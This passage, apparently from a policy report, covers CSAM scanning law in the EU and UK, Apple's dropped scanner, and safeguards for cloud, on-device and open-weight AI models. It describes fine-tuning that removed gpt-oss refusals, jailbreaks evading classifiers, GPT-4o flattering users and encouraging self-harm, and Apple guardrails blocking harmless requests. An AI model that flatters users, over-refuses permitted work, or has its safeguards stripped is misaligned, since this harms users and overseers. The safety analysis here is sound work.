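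*Bugs in our Pockets* gives this distinction little weight, arguing that its analysis holds no matter whom the scanner notifies. The argument is persuasive for notifications to parents. A notification might out a gay teenager to their family, and a controlling partner could misuse a similar feature to watch an adult. Apple had considered the second danger. It limited the feature to child accounts, and anyone forced into such an account would see a warning before the phone notified anyone else.

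Their argument is weaker for a check that only warns the phone's user. A government has no list of suspects to demand, and a false match creates no record outside the phone. An update could still repurpose a filter that only blocks by adding a reporting function, but an update could do the same to any software on the phone, and the company would have to build the whole reporting system that Apple abandoned.

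### The lawsuits over not scanning

Apple has since faced lawsuits for leaving abuse images in iCloud undetected. In 2024 two women sued in federal court in San José under the pseudonyms Amy and Jessica. People had stored and shared images of the women's childhood abuse on iCloud for years. The women said that Apple knew about the problem, chose not to use available detection tools, and dropped NeuralHash while extending encryption. They wanted to represent about 2,680 victims, and asked for $32.8 billion and an order making Apple change iCloud.

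Judge Noël Wise dismissed the first version of the complaint but let the plaintiffs rewrite it. On 14 July 2026 she dismissed the new version permanently. She held that Section 230 bars the suit because it tried to make Apple liable for failing to remove or block what its users had stored. She noted that federal law does not require Apple to use existing technology, or develop new technology, to find child sexual abuse material. Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures* reports her view that the victims "deserve better" and that both Apple and lawmakers should act. The plaintiffs' lawyer, James Marsh, said after the ruling that they were considering an appeal.

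Under this ruling, a storage company is not liable to victims for deciding not to scan, even if it has already designed a scanner and put it aside. The ruling offers less protection to a company whose own model generates an illegal image, because the plaintiffs' case was about files that users had uploaded.

West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, sued Apple in February 2026 under the state's consumer-protection law. The state calls it the first such case by a government. *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports the state's claim that Apple's business practices and design decisions shield child sexual abuse material from detection. The case had moved to federal court but went back to state court in July, and neither court had decided whether the claim was valid.

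West Virginia has framed its claim around Apple's own conduct, as Virginia and Oregon did in their suits over Grok, but this may not be enough to get past Section 230. The two women also complained about a decision by Apple, and Judge Wise still treated their case as one about users' files. A state court does not have to follow her ruling, and West Virginia would have a stronger case if it could show that Apple misled customers about what it does to keep abuse images off iCloud.

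## Can governments require scanning on the user's device?

Apple could abandon its scanner because no government had ordered it to build one. The EU has debated since 2022 whether to issue such orders, and Britain announced in September 2026 that it would legislate for a different kind of check on phones. As of 5 December 2026, no EU law requires a company to search its customers' devices. Britain has a power that could lead to such a requirement for messaging apps, but it has only promised a bill for its newer plan.

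### The EU's detection orders

On 11 May 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a regulation on child sexual abuse that opponents call "Chat Control". Companies' scanning had been voluntary, which the Commission thought inadequate, according to Pingen's *CSAM Regulation* (2025). The proposal's main tool was the detection order, with which an authority could require a particular service to search for abuse images or for grooming (an adult approaching a child online to abuse them). A new EU Centre would supply verified data for these searches.

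The proposal also covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which a messaging company could have searched only by client-side scanning, much as Apple had planned to do with iCloud photos. Academics, privacy groups and several governments objected that this amounted to blanket surveillance, which is hard to reconcile with the EU's ban on general monitoring.

The European Parliament adopted a narrower position in November 2023. It kept detection orders but wanted each one to be approved by a judicial authority, limited in time, and used only as a last resort, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Parliament also rejected scanning of end-to-end encrypted content.

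The Council, where national governments negotiate, took two more years to agree on a position. Seven countries in a row failed to broker one, according to *Chat Control is in the final stretch* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups. Denmark, which chaired the Council in late 2025, first tried to revive compulsory scanning, even for encrypted services, but gave up in the autumn after Germany and others resisted. On 26 November 2025 the governments agreed on a text with no mandatory detection. Services would have to assess and reduce the risk of abuse, and authorities could order them to remove or block illegal material. Companies could keep scanning voluntarily, with no end date.

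By then, the two sides had in a sense swapped positions. Meister (2026) reports in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* that the Council wants to let services scan all their users, while Parliament wants to require them to scan suspects. Under the Council's version, scanning is voluntary for the company but not for its users. Users who are not suspects are better off under Parliament's compulsory version, because nobody would search their messages.

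Since December 2025, negotiators from the three institutions have been trying to merge their versions in trilogue meetings. By June 2026 they had provisionally agreed that the regulation would not oblige anyone to decrypt data or create access to end-to-end encrypted data. According to the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2026), encrypted messages stay within the regulation's scope, subject to that assurance, although journalists have often described them as excluded. A scanner on the phone decrypts nothing because it reads the message before it is encrypted, so opponents of such scanning would have to rely on another part of the same clause, under which the regulation does not "circumvent" security measures.

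### The temporary law

A company that scans private messages in the EU needs legal permission, because the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of communications. In December 2020, an update to telecoms law extended the directive to messaging apps and webmail, which made some companies' existing scanning unlawful. The EU passed a temporary exemption in 2021 and later extended it to 3 April 2026. The exemption lifts the confidentiality rules for companies that want to scan but does not require scanning, and companies still need a separate legal basis under data-protection law.

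In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the law by two years. Parliament wanted a much narrower exemption, and two rounds of talks failed. On 26 March 2026 its members rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, and the law lapsed on 3 April.

In June, Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, urged governments to go ahead with the proposal that Parliament had voted down. The Council's presidency conceded that this would be unprecedented. The old law had expired and could not be extended, so the Council adopted the whole text again as a new one and sent it to Parliament for a second reading. At that stage a text passes unless an absolute majority of all members, 360 votes, rejects it. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* (2026) records that on 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the text, 276 voted against rejection and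 17 abstained. The text therefore survived, although most of those voting opposed it. EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) adds that more than 100 members were absent from this last session before the summer, and that their absence in effect counted as support.

Several amendments fell short of the same threshold. A proposal to limit searches to specific suspects got 322 votes, a ban on searching for unknown images got 345, and a ban on searching for grooming got 346. Parliament did pass an exemption for encrypted services, which the Council accepted on 23 July. The new law has applied since 31 July and runs until 3 April 2028.

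The exemption in Article 1 of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) covers communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". "Will be" covers a message that the sender has typed but the app has not yet encrypted, which is when a scanner on the phone would read it. EDRi interprets the clause this way, and France seems to have feared the same reading. In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), France expressed "serious concern" that the wording was very broad, and agreed only because it did not want to delay the law. CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* reports that the Council made clear that accepting the clause does not bind it in the talks on the permanent law.

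WhatsApp and Signal are therefore outside the temporary law, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). The companies that scan voluntarily are Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the French social app Yubo. They may not scan audio. They must use the least intrusive technology available, tell users that they are scanning, and delete the data they keep about a suspected case within 12 months. A person must confirm a new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it to the police, but the law does not require this for a match with a known image.

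### What was still in dispute

The sixth trilogue, on 29 September 2026, produced a deal on the EU Centre's tasks but not on private messages. Public content had been less contentious. According to Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026), the negotiators largely accepted that the EU Centre could search public posts and that companies could do so voluntarily. They had not settled whether an authority could compel a company to search, or whether that authority had to be a court.

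Ireland, which held the Council's presidency, suggested "search plans" for private content. In its plan, a company would set out which technology it would use and how it would avoid errors. The search would focus on specific parts of a service or, where possible, individual users. Germany's negotiators had opposed the idea beforehand because they did not know what a search plan was. The phrase "where possible" leaves companies a lot of room, since a company could call its entire photo-sharing feature a specific part of the service.

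The Council feared that targeted searches would find less than companies find now, and its members were divided. According to the presidency's report on the meeting, as summarised in *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), some governments opposed orders against named users, while others opposed any order that led to indiscriminate scanning. The presidency therefore had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages.

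By 18 November, according to a leaked German diplomatic cable, at least nine governments wanted companies to be allowed to scan for known images, new images and grooming. Several others would have left out grooming, and some wanted known images only. Parliament's negotiators insisted that scanning be limited to known images and named users, and that a judge approve it. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that the Irish presidency was considering bypassing the negotiators and approaching the leaders of Parliament's political groups. Ireland denied contacting those leaders. Markéta Gregorová, the Greens' negotiator, told Rudl that Parliament was firm because any text allowing mass surveillance would be illegal and would fail in court.

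A leaked Irish proposal then reopened the encryption question, which had seemed closed. The proposal, which the French outlet Contexte published on 1 December, drops the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit scanning on the device (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The governments' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the next trilogue is due on 8 December. Reuter considers it far from certain that the negotiators will finish then. If they don't, the temporary law continues.

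Even under the Irish proposal, no government would order companies to scan phones. The choice would stay with the company, but it may not be entirely free, because the same regulation would require services that find a risk of abuse to reduce it, mostly by means they pick themselves. A messaging company under pressure from a regulator might decide that a scanner was the easiest way to show it had acted. American courts have worried that this kind of encouragement can turn a private search into a government one.

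### Does the scanning work?

Officials have better evidence that scanning produces reports than that those reports are accurate. The temporary law's preamble says voluntary scanning plays a "valuable role" in identifying and rescuing victims. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, expressed grave concern for criminal investigations when Parliament let the old law lapse in March. Her concern was a forecast, but the gap of almost four months should eventually allow a comparison with the periods before and after.

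There is much less information on errors. Companies that use the exemption must publish yearly reports with the number and rate of false positives for each technology. The first reports are due six months after the law took effect, around the end of January 2027. The German group Digitale Gesellschaft cites the Commission's own assessment of voluntary scanning, which is inconclusive on whether scanning everyone is proportionate.

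The Council also treats the number of detections as a measure of success when it worries about finding less. That measure can mislead, since nearly all of Amazon's million reports on its training data were false. Those reports came from hash matching with a loose threshold, and the temporary law lets companies report hash matches without a human check.

### Child-protection groups and cryptographers

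Child-protection groups first point to children whose abuse images are already circulating. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British charity that finds abuse images and has them removed, argued in November 2025 that matching known images is effective, respects privacy and is already in use. On this view, a check that looks only for listed images reveals nothing about other photos. A coalition of children's-rights advocates, which the network Eurochild quoted in December 2025, wants a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of abuse, including grooming. Matching can't find images of new abuse that aren't yet on a list, and detecting grooming might prevent the abuse altogether. Supporters also blame unstable law for poor results. The Commission's representative told governments in November that legal uncertainty keeps some companies from searching at scale across the EU. Spain's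 representative said that Spanish groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok.

*Bugs in our Pockets* compares client-side scanning to bulk interception, spread over every device instead of a few cables. A government that can require scanning against one list can also require a longer list. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament and one of the regulation's most persistent opponents, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning just before the ambassadors met. In its *GEC Steering Committee Statement on Council of the EU Position*, the Global Encryption Coalition welcomes Parliament's and the Council's opposition to compulsory client-side scanning in encrypted services, but expects the Commission to keep pressing for it. Critics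 also argue that children need encryption. Lawmakers partly agree, since the temporary law's preamble calls confidential communication a prerequisite for victims who want to confide in an adult or a lawyer.

The two camps disagree less about mathematics than it may appear. The IWF's argument is strongest for known images, where matching is fairly precise and the false-match arithmetic can be favourable. It does not extend to the broader scanning that nine governments want, because detecting new images and grooming requires classifiers, whose errors would overwhelm any system that searches everyone and reports what it finds. The danger of a longer list exists even when matching is perfect, so better accuracy can't remove it. An outside check on the list might, but Apple's critics doubted that even Apple's safeguards would have provided one. Limiting searches to suspects would remove most of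 both problems, but it would also miss nearly all the offenders whom nobody suspects yet, the people scanning was supposed to find.

The TikTok example is weaker than it looks because most TikTok videos are public, and the negotiators had few disagreements about searching public content.

### Britain's notice power

Britain put its own version into law in 2023. Under section 121 of the Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom can issue a notice requiring a search engine, or a service where users share content with each other, to use accredited technology to find and remove child sexual abuse content or to prevent users from encountering it. This power extends to private messages, but a notice about terrorism content can cover only what people communicate publicly. Ofcom can also require a company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find suitable technology for detecting child sexual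 abuse content.

Ofcom can issue a notice only if it considers the notice necessary and proportionate, and it must first obtain a report from an expert. It must also weigh the effects on privacy and free expression and consider whether a less intrusive measure would work. Ofcom, or a body it appoints, must have accredited the technology as meeting minimum standards of accuracy approved by a minister. The Act sets no number for these standards, so Ofcom and the minister decide how many innocent people a scanner may flag.

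Section 121 does not mention phones, but an end-to-end encrypted messaging service that received a notice about private messages could hardly comply without scanning them on the device or giving up the encryption. This was the main dispute over the bill. In September 2023 Lord Parkinson, the minister steering it through the House of Lords, said that Ofcom could issue a notice only where it was technically feasible and the technology had met the accuracy standards. This reassured supporters of encryption, but the power stayed in the Act, and a later minister could consider a scanner feasible that Parkinson would not have.

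The notice goes to the company that runs the service. Apple might receive one for iMessage but not simply because it makes the iPhone.

### Blocking nudity on children's phones

The newer British plan targets the phone itself. On 8 June 2026 the government began negotiating with Apple and Google to make it impossible for children to take, send or view nude images on their devices. On 9 September it announced that the companies had made progress but not enough, and that it would legislate. The UK Government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* sets out three principles. Phones must block nude images for under-18s across all features, including the camera and other companies' apps. The filter must be on by default, so parents don't have to do anything. Only adults who prove their age can lift it.

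The government gave no date for the bill and said it would reconsider whether the bill was needed if the companies acted on their own. It is also considering a law for the apps that children use.

The plan resembles Apple's Communication Safety more than the scanner Apple dropped. A classifier would check for nudity, and the phone would block the picture from being taken or shown. The government did not specify whether the phone would also notify anyone. The three principles don't require it to, and if it doesn't, a fairly high error rate might be tolerable, as it was for Communication Safety. Depending on the method, though, the age check might send data such as a face scan or an identity document off the phone, even when the picture stays on it.

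The filter would also apply to many adults, because the phone would treat anyone who declined to prove their age as a child. Parents would have no say over the filter on their own child's phone, whereas they could choose whether to turn on Communication Safety.

The government supports the plan with figures from the IWF. In 2024, 91% of the charity's reports of online abuse contained images that children had made of themselves. Its Report Remove service, which helps young people get such images taken down, received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022, 394 in 2025, and more in six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. This is why the government wants to act on the child's own camera, where a list of known images can't detect new ones. But the figures are not evidence that a filter would work, and the government published no error rates with the plan. No classifier meets the standard of "impossible".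 Some pictures will get through, and a groomer can ask a child to use an older phone.

In November campaigners made a broader request, that every phone block CSAM. Proof of age wouldn't help, because CSAM is illegal for adults too, so the phone would have to tell abuse from legal nudity. It could detect known images with a fingerprint list like Apple's, and people would again ask who controls the list. Detecting new images would require a classifier that judges the age of the person pictured, which is harder than detecting nudity.

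The plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Who must act | What is checked | What leaves the device | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, 2022 | Messaging and hosting services that receive an order | Images and grooming, including in encrypted messages | Reports of what the scan finds | Not the user |
| Parliament's position in the 2026 talks | Services under a judge's order | Known images, for named users, outside encrypted messages | The messages already pass through the company, which reports matches | Not the user |
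| EU temporary law, until April 2028 | Nobody; companies may scan | Images and text in unencrypted messages | The same | The company |
| Section 121, UK | A service that receives Ofcom's notice | Child abuse content, public or private | Depends on the technology | Not the user |
| UK nudity plan | Makers of devices, perhaps also of apps | Nude images in the camera and apps | Unsettled; possibly proof of age | An adult who proves their age |

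### Would any of this reach a local AI model?

The EU's temporary law covers services that carry messages between people over the internet, such as chat apps, internet calls and webmail. Someone who types a request into a model running on their own laptop is not communicating with another person, and no service carries the request.

The permanent regulation would add hosting services, but a model running locally does not store anything for anyone else. The part of the regulation that comes closest to covering AI is its definition of abuse material. Negotiators have provisionally agreed to include handbooks that explain how to find, groom and abuse children, which a model could write. But according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the trilogue on 11 May 2026 and next steps* (2026), the presidency insisted that authorities could send removal orders only to hosting services. The regulation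 would therefore apply to such a handbook once its maker uploaded it to a hosting service. In June, negotiators were also still discussing duties for app stores. Those duties could affect how people obtain an app with a model inside, but would not involve checking what the model produces.

Section 121 has a similar limit, because a model on a home computer does not let users share anything with each other. Britain's new power over "AI services" probably does not apply to such a model either.

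The nudity plan would come closest. If phones must block nude images in every app, the block would also apply to an image editor that runs entirely on the phone. If a 15-year-old used one to undress a classmate's photo, the phone should block the result. The filter would not need to detect that a model had made the picture, or which model it was. It is unclear whether the bill will cover home computers. The filter would be off for adults who had proved their age, and they could run an open-weight image model at home without meeting any of these checks until they sent a picture through a service that scans.

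## How does safety design differ between a cloud service, a shipped on-device model and downloadable weights?

A phone maker can put a filter around its model. A cloud company can add several more layers and change them at any time. An image model downloaded to a home computer has none of these checks, so any safeguard against producing abusive pictures has to be built into the model itself.

| Safeguard | Cloud service | Shipped on-device model | Downloadable weights |
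|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Works | Works | Works, and a downloader needs real effort to reverse it |
| Training the model to refuse | Works against most users | Works against most users | A downloader can train the refusals away |
| Filters on requests and answers | The company runs them and can adjust them at any hour | The company ships them and corrects them by update | A downloader can leave them out |
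| Account bans | Available | Available only if the feature needs an account | Not available |
| Repair after release | Possible the same day, for everyone | Arrives with an update | Reaches only people who choose to install it |

### A cloud company can repair its mistakes

A cloud developer trains its model to refuse certain requests and runs classifiers on users' messages and the model's answers. Users regularly find jailbreaks, wordings that get a model to ignore its training, but a classifier may still stop the resulting answer. The developer can also have employees review flagged cases and ban accounts, as OpenAI does with abuse images. All of these safeguards can fail. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that jailbreaks defeat even these classifiers and take little effort to find.

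The cloud company's main advantage is that it can undo a mistake for everyone at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous one. OpenAI cannot do this for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

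Some cloud developers let customers pay to fine-tune a private copy of a closed model. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have weakened safeguards through these services too. But the developer receives the customer's training data, so it can inspect the data and refuse the job.

All these powers protect people only if the company uses them. xAI had every one of them while Grok was undressing strangers in public.

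### A phone carries its filter with it

Apple lets app makers use the language model on recent iPhones through programming tools. Apple's *Foundation Models* lists uses such as summarising text, analysing images and writing game dialogue. Apps can also send harder tasks to Apple's sealed servers.

According to Apple documentation quoted in NatashaTheRobot's *Introduction to Apple's FoundationModels*, the company trained its on-device model to handle sensitive topics with care and added "guardrails", filters that flag self-harm, violence and adult sexual material in both requests and answers. Apple also expects app makers to look for the risks particular to their own apps, and it introduces them to the subject in a recorded training session, *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025).

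Developers soon complained about false alarms. One wrote on Apple's forum, in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, that the guardrails rejected political reporting from mainstream outlets and any article about someone dying. Another developer makes an app that interrupts people who open social media and asks them to talk through their reasons. Many of its users struggle with their mental health, so the app asks the model whether the person seems to be in deep distress, and if so shows crisis resources. In *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, the developer reports that the guardrails, though meant partly to reduce self-harm, often blocked that question and kept the app from offering help.

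A cloud company would see such refusals in its logs and could loosen the filter the same day. Apple does not receive the prompts, so it depends on developers to report the problem. In *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, an Apple employee advises a developer to reword the prompt or, if the text is harmless, to send Apple a report with the example. By iOS 27, a year later, the framework offered a more permissive setting for plain-text answers. But a developer in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* could not find a way to use it for structured data, and the filter was still blocking a harmless sporting name.

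When the filter blocks something harmless, it annoys the user but does little damage, since the phone doesn't report the user to anyone. The effects are harder to judge when the filter lets a harmful answer through, because Apple has no record of it and hears about it only if the user complains.

An update that fixes the filter or the model can also disrupt the apps that rely on them. Apple advises app developers to keep separate versions of their prompts for different versions of the model.

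Google has a similar arrangement on Android for its small model, Gemini Nano. According to Google's developer documentation, the model runs inside a system service called AICore, which applies safety filters, keeps the model updated, and stores no record of a request after processing it. Like Apple, Google therefore has difficulty noticing what its filters miss.

Apple's framework also accepts open models that an app maker converts to run on the phone. Apple had no part in training these models, so their safety depends largely on how their original developers trained them.

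### OpenAI attacks its own model

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can get around both filters and refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They write that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the realistic aim is to make this difficult.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI investigated whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

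*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which OpenAI staff played an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. The staff used OpenAI's own training tools, which are better than most attackers would have.

Retraining removed almost all of the model's refusals, and the model kept its general abilities. On a test that asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the retrained model did better than the human experts. Part of that gain came from greater capability, since the team had also trained the model on biology and on searching the web. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in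 laboratory protocols.

In cybersecurity the extra training achieved little. The model's score on professional-level hacking exercises rose by less than the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need about 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of them at least once. Neither the model nor o3, then OpenAI's strong closed model, solved any of the simulated computer networks without hints. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, which training on hacking did not fix.

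OpenAI concluded that neither danger was serious enough to stop the release. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of the company's biology tests and trailed it on the others. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High". On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, the retrained model scored about as well as o3 and three to five points above the open-weight DeepSeek R1. The comparison with other open models probably overstates the danger of gpt-oss, because the team did not retrain the rivals in the same way.

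Measuring each release against what is already available gives a company a weaker argument than it may seem, because every developer can truthfully report that its model adds only a little risk while the releases together raise risk to a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues note this problem and recommend looking at the absolute level of risk as well.

Open-weight models have improved quickly. Amazon (2026) released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December. Ergo solved 65.4% of software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, more than two closed models of the previous generation, GPT-5.5 (55.3%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (40.8%), but well below the current Claude Opus 5.5 (85.3%). Amazon presents the release mainly as a way to give customers control, since they can run Ergo on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data.

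For now, Ergo's size limits who can use this freedom. Amazon lists 598 billion weights on the model's Hugging Face page, and these would take up about 300 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. LeMagIT's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) predicts that the model will be hard to run on a company's own premises. Many people will therefore use it through hosts, which can filter requests. This protection is accidental and weakens as computers improve and engineers compress models further.

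### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If downloaders can remove safeguards added at the end of training, a developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase of training on huge amounts of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

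The filter has up to two stages. A program first searches each document for words on a list drawn from papers on dangerous biology. More than nine in ten documents contain fewer than two of these words and are kept. A small classifier can then check the rest, so that some harmless biology documents are kept too. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. With both stages, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

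O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to bioweapons work but harmless in itself. Random guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the ordinary model on unrelated subjects.

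The team then attacked its own models with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the biology missing from their training data. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models given the best existing protections after pretraining.

Companies often train open models further on their own documents, which can unintentionally remove safeguards. When the team fine-tuned its models on Wikipedia text, the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology did not increase. The same fine-tuning quickly disabled circuit breaking, an alternative protection that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

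The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which would use only a small part of the million-dollar budget OpenAI imagined for an attacker. *Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that filtering stops hobbyists and careless companies, but it doesn't show how well a filtered model would resist a determined laboratory.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied to it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it used the passage much as an unfiltered model would. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the right passage with a search tool doesn't need the model as much. That is fair for simple facts, but less reassuring when the hard part is putting many passages together, which a capable model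 might do well.

### Why halving the data was not enough

OpenAI had tried something similar with gpt-oss, with almost no effect. It filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general abilities that was trained on the full biology data. After OpenAI had trained both models not to refuse, they did about equally well on biology.

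The two findings are probably compatible. A model trained on half the textbooks on a subject still learns the subject, while O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything that mentioned the relevant terms. Casper and colleagues also suspect that the details of filtering matter, but they can't confirm this because developers rarely publish how much they filtered. O'Brien and colleagues likewise complained that several leading developers said they filtered their data for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

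Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering works when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has not worked well for narrow scientific topics or for habits such as toxic language. Whether it would work for hacking is an open question because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

### Safeguards in 2026

In 2026, Rathi, who works at Anthropic, and Radford looked for a more precise filter. A filter that classifies whole documents must keep or discard all of a long farming article, even if only two sentences are about infectious disease. Their filter classifies each token and hides only the relevant ones. They lacked the resources to train models capable enough to be dangerous, so they tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping ordinary biology.

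The largest filtered model knew as little medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were filtered instead, the factor was only about 30. The gap grew with model size, which is encouraging because worries about misuse concern large models. Filtering slightly reduced performance in biology but not in other subjects.

An attacker needed about 13 times as many tokens to restore filtered knowledge by fine-tuning as to restore knowledge that a model's makers had tried to erase after training, a method called "unlearning". But for every method, the bigger the model, the less fine-tuning the attack needed relative to the original training, though this proportion fell more slowly for filtering than for unlearning. The largest model had only 1.8 billion weights, fewer than the one inside the Palabrita word game, so these results may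 not apply to Ergo.

Rathi and Radford found that not knowing about a topic can make a model better at refusing questions about it. After some refusal training, their token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. Their explanation is that the filtered model only has to notice that a topic is unfamiliar.

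Data filtering requires a developer to train a model from scratch, and it also deprives legitimate researchers of the dangerous knowledge. A developer can instead gather that knowledge in one part of the model and remove that part before release. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) did this by letting dangerous text change only certain weights during pretraining, then setting those weights to zero.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, applied the idea to finished models. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which a router picks a few of many small sub-networks, called experts, to process each token. They added new experts and trained the model so that knowledge about biological or cyber attacks moved into them. The developer can give the complete model to approved researchers and publish a copy without those experts.

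The published copy of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 scored 32.4% on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge, down from 83.2%. Its score on a general-knowledge exam fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, mostly in subjects close to biology. After 250 million tokens of ordinary further training, the copy scored 42.8% on WMDP-Bio, while the model treated with the best unlearning method had recovered to 78.3%. The result was weaker on Intern-S2, where the copy's score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%.

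Jin and colleagues describe this as removal that survives fine-tuning, but they did the further training while the extra experts were still in place to absorb dangerous knowledge, and cut them out afterwards. A downloader receives the model without those experts, so anything the model learns from new training goes into the parts that remain. The experiment shows that a developer can finish training a model without the knowledge coming back, but not yet that the published copy would resist an attack like the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

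*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering training data among the most durable defences, but advises developers not to rely on it alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that publishing the weights of certain models could enable acute misuse, even with safeguards. For those models, the remaining option is to keep the weights private. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), official bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised restricting release as one of the strongest safeguards, but there is no clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

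### What image models learned from

A dataset used to train image models turned out to contain links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION-5B, which a German non-profit published in 2022, lists more than five billion links to pictures on the web, with captions. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight image model, were trained on parts of it. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected of pointing to CSAM. He could not lawfully collect the pictures, so he combined the dataset's safety scores with hash matching and had a Canadian child-protection centre verify the results. Outside organisations confirmed about a thousand.

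Thiel did not think these entries alone explained why the models could produce abuse images. A model that has learned what children and adult pornography look like can combine the two. He thought the entries probably still had some effect, especially for victims whose pictures appeared repeatedly. Removing a few thousand links is therefore necessary for the victims' sake but does little to remove the models' ability to produce such images. To remove it, a developer has to keep either sexual material or pictures of children out of the training data, or at least avoid training one model on both.

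Developers have since done some of this. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 published a new version without 2,236 suspect links. In 2024 OpenAI, Google, Meta, Stability AI and others signed principles from the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human that ask developers to search their training data for CSAM and to keep images of children separate from sexual content. Amazon has used hash checks to search its own training data.

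The older models are still available. Runway, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed the model from Hugging Face in August 2024, but many people already had copies and others uploaded it again. Casper and colleagues describe modified open image models as the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM.

Offenders can also train a model on the kind of material its developer left out. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the new law, describes offenders who train ordinary image models on large collections of abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation found a web page linking to such models for 128 named victims. It also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Filtering the original training data makes this harder, but someone who already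 has abusive material can train the model on it.

### Testing for images that nobody may possess

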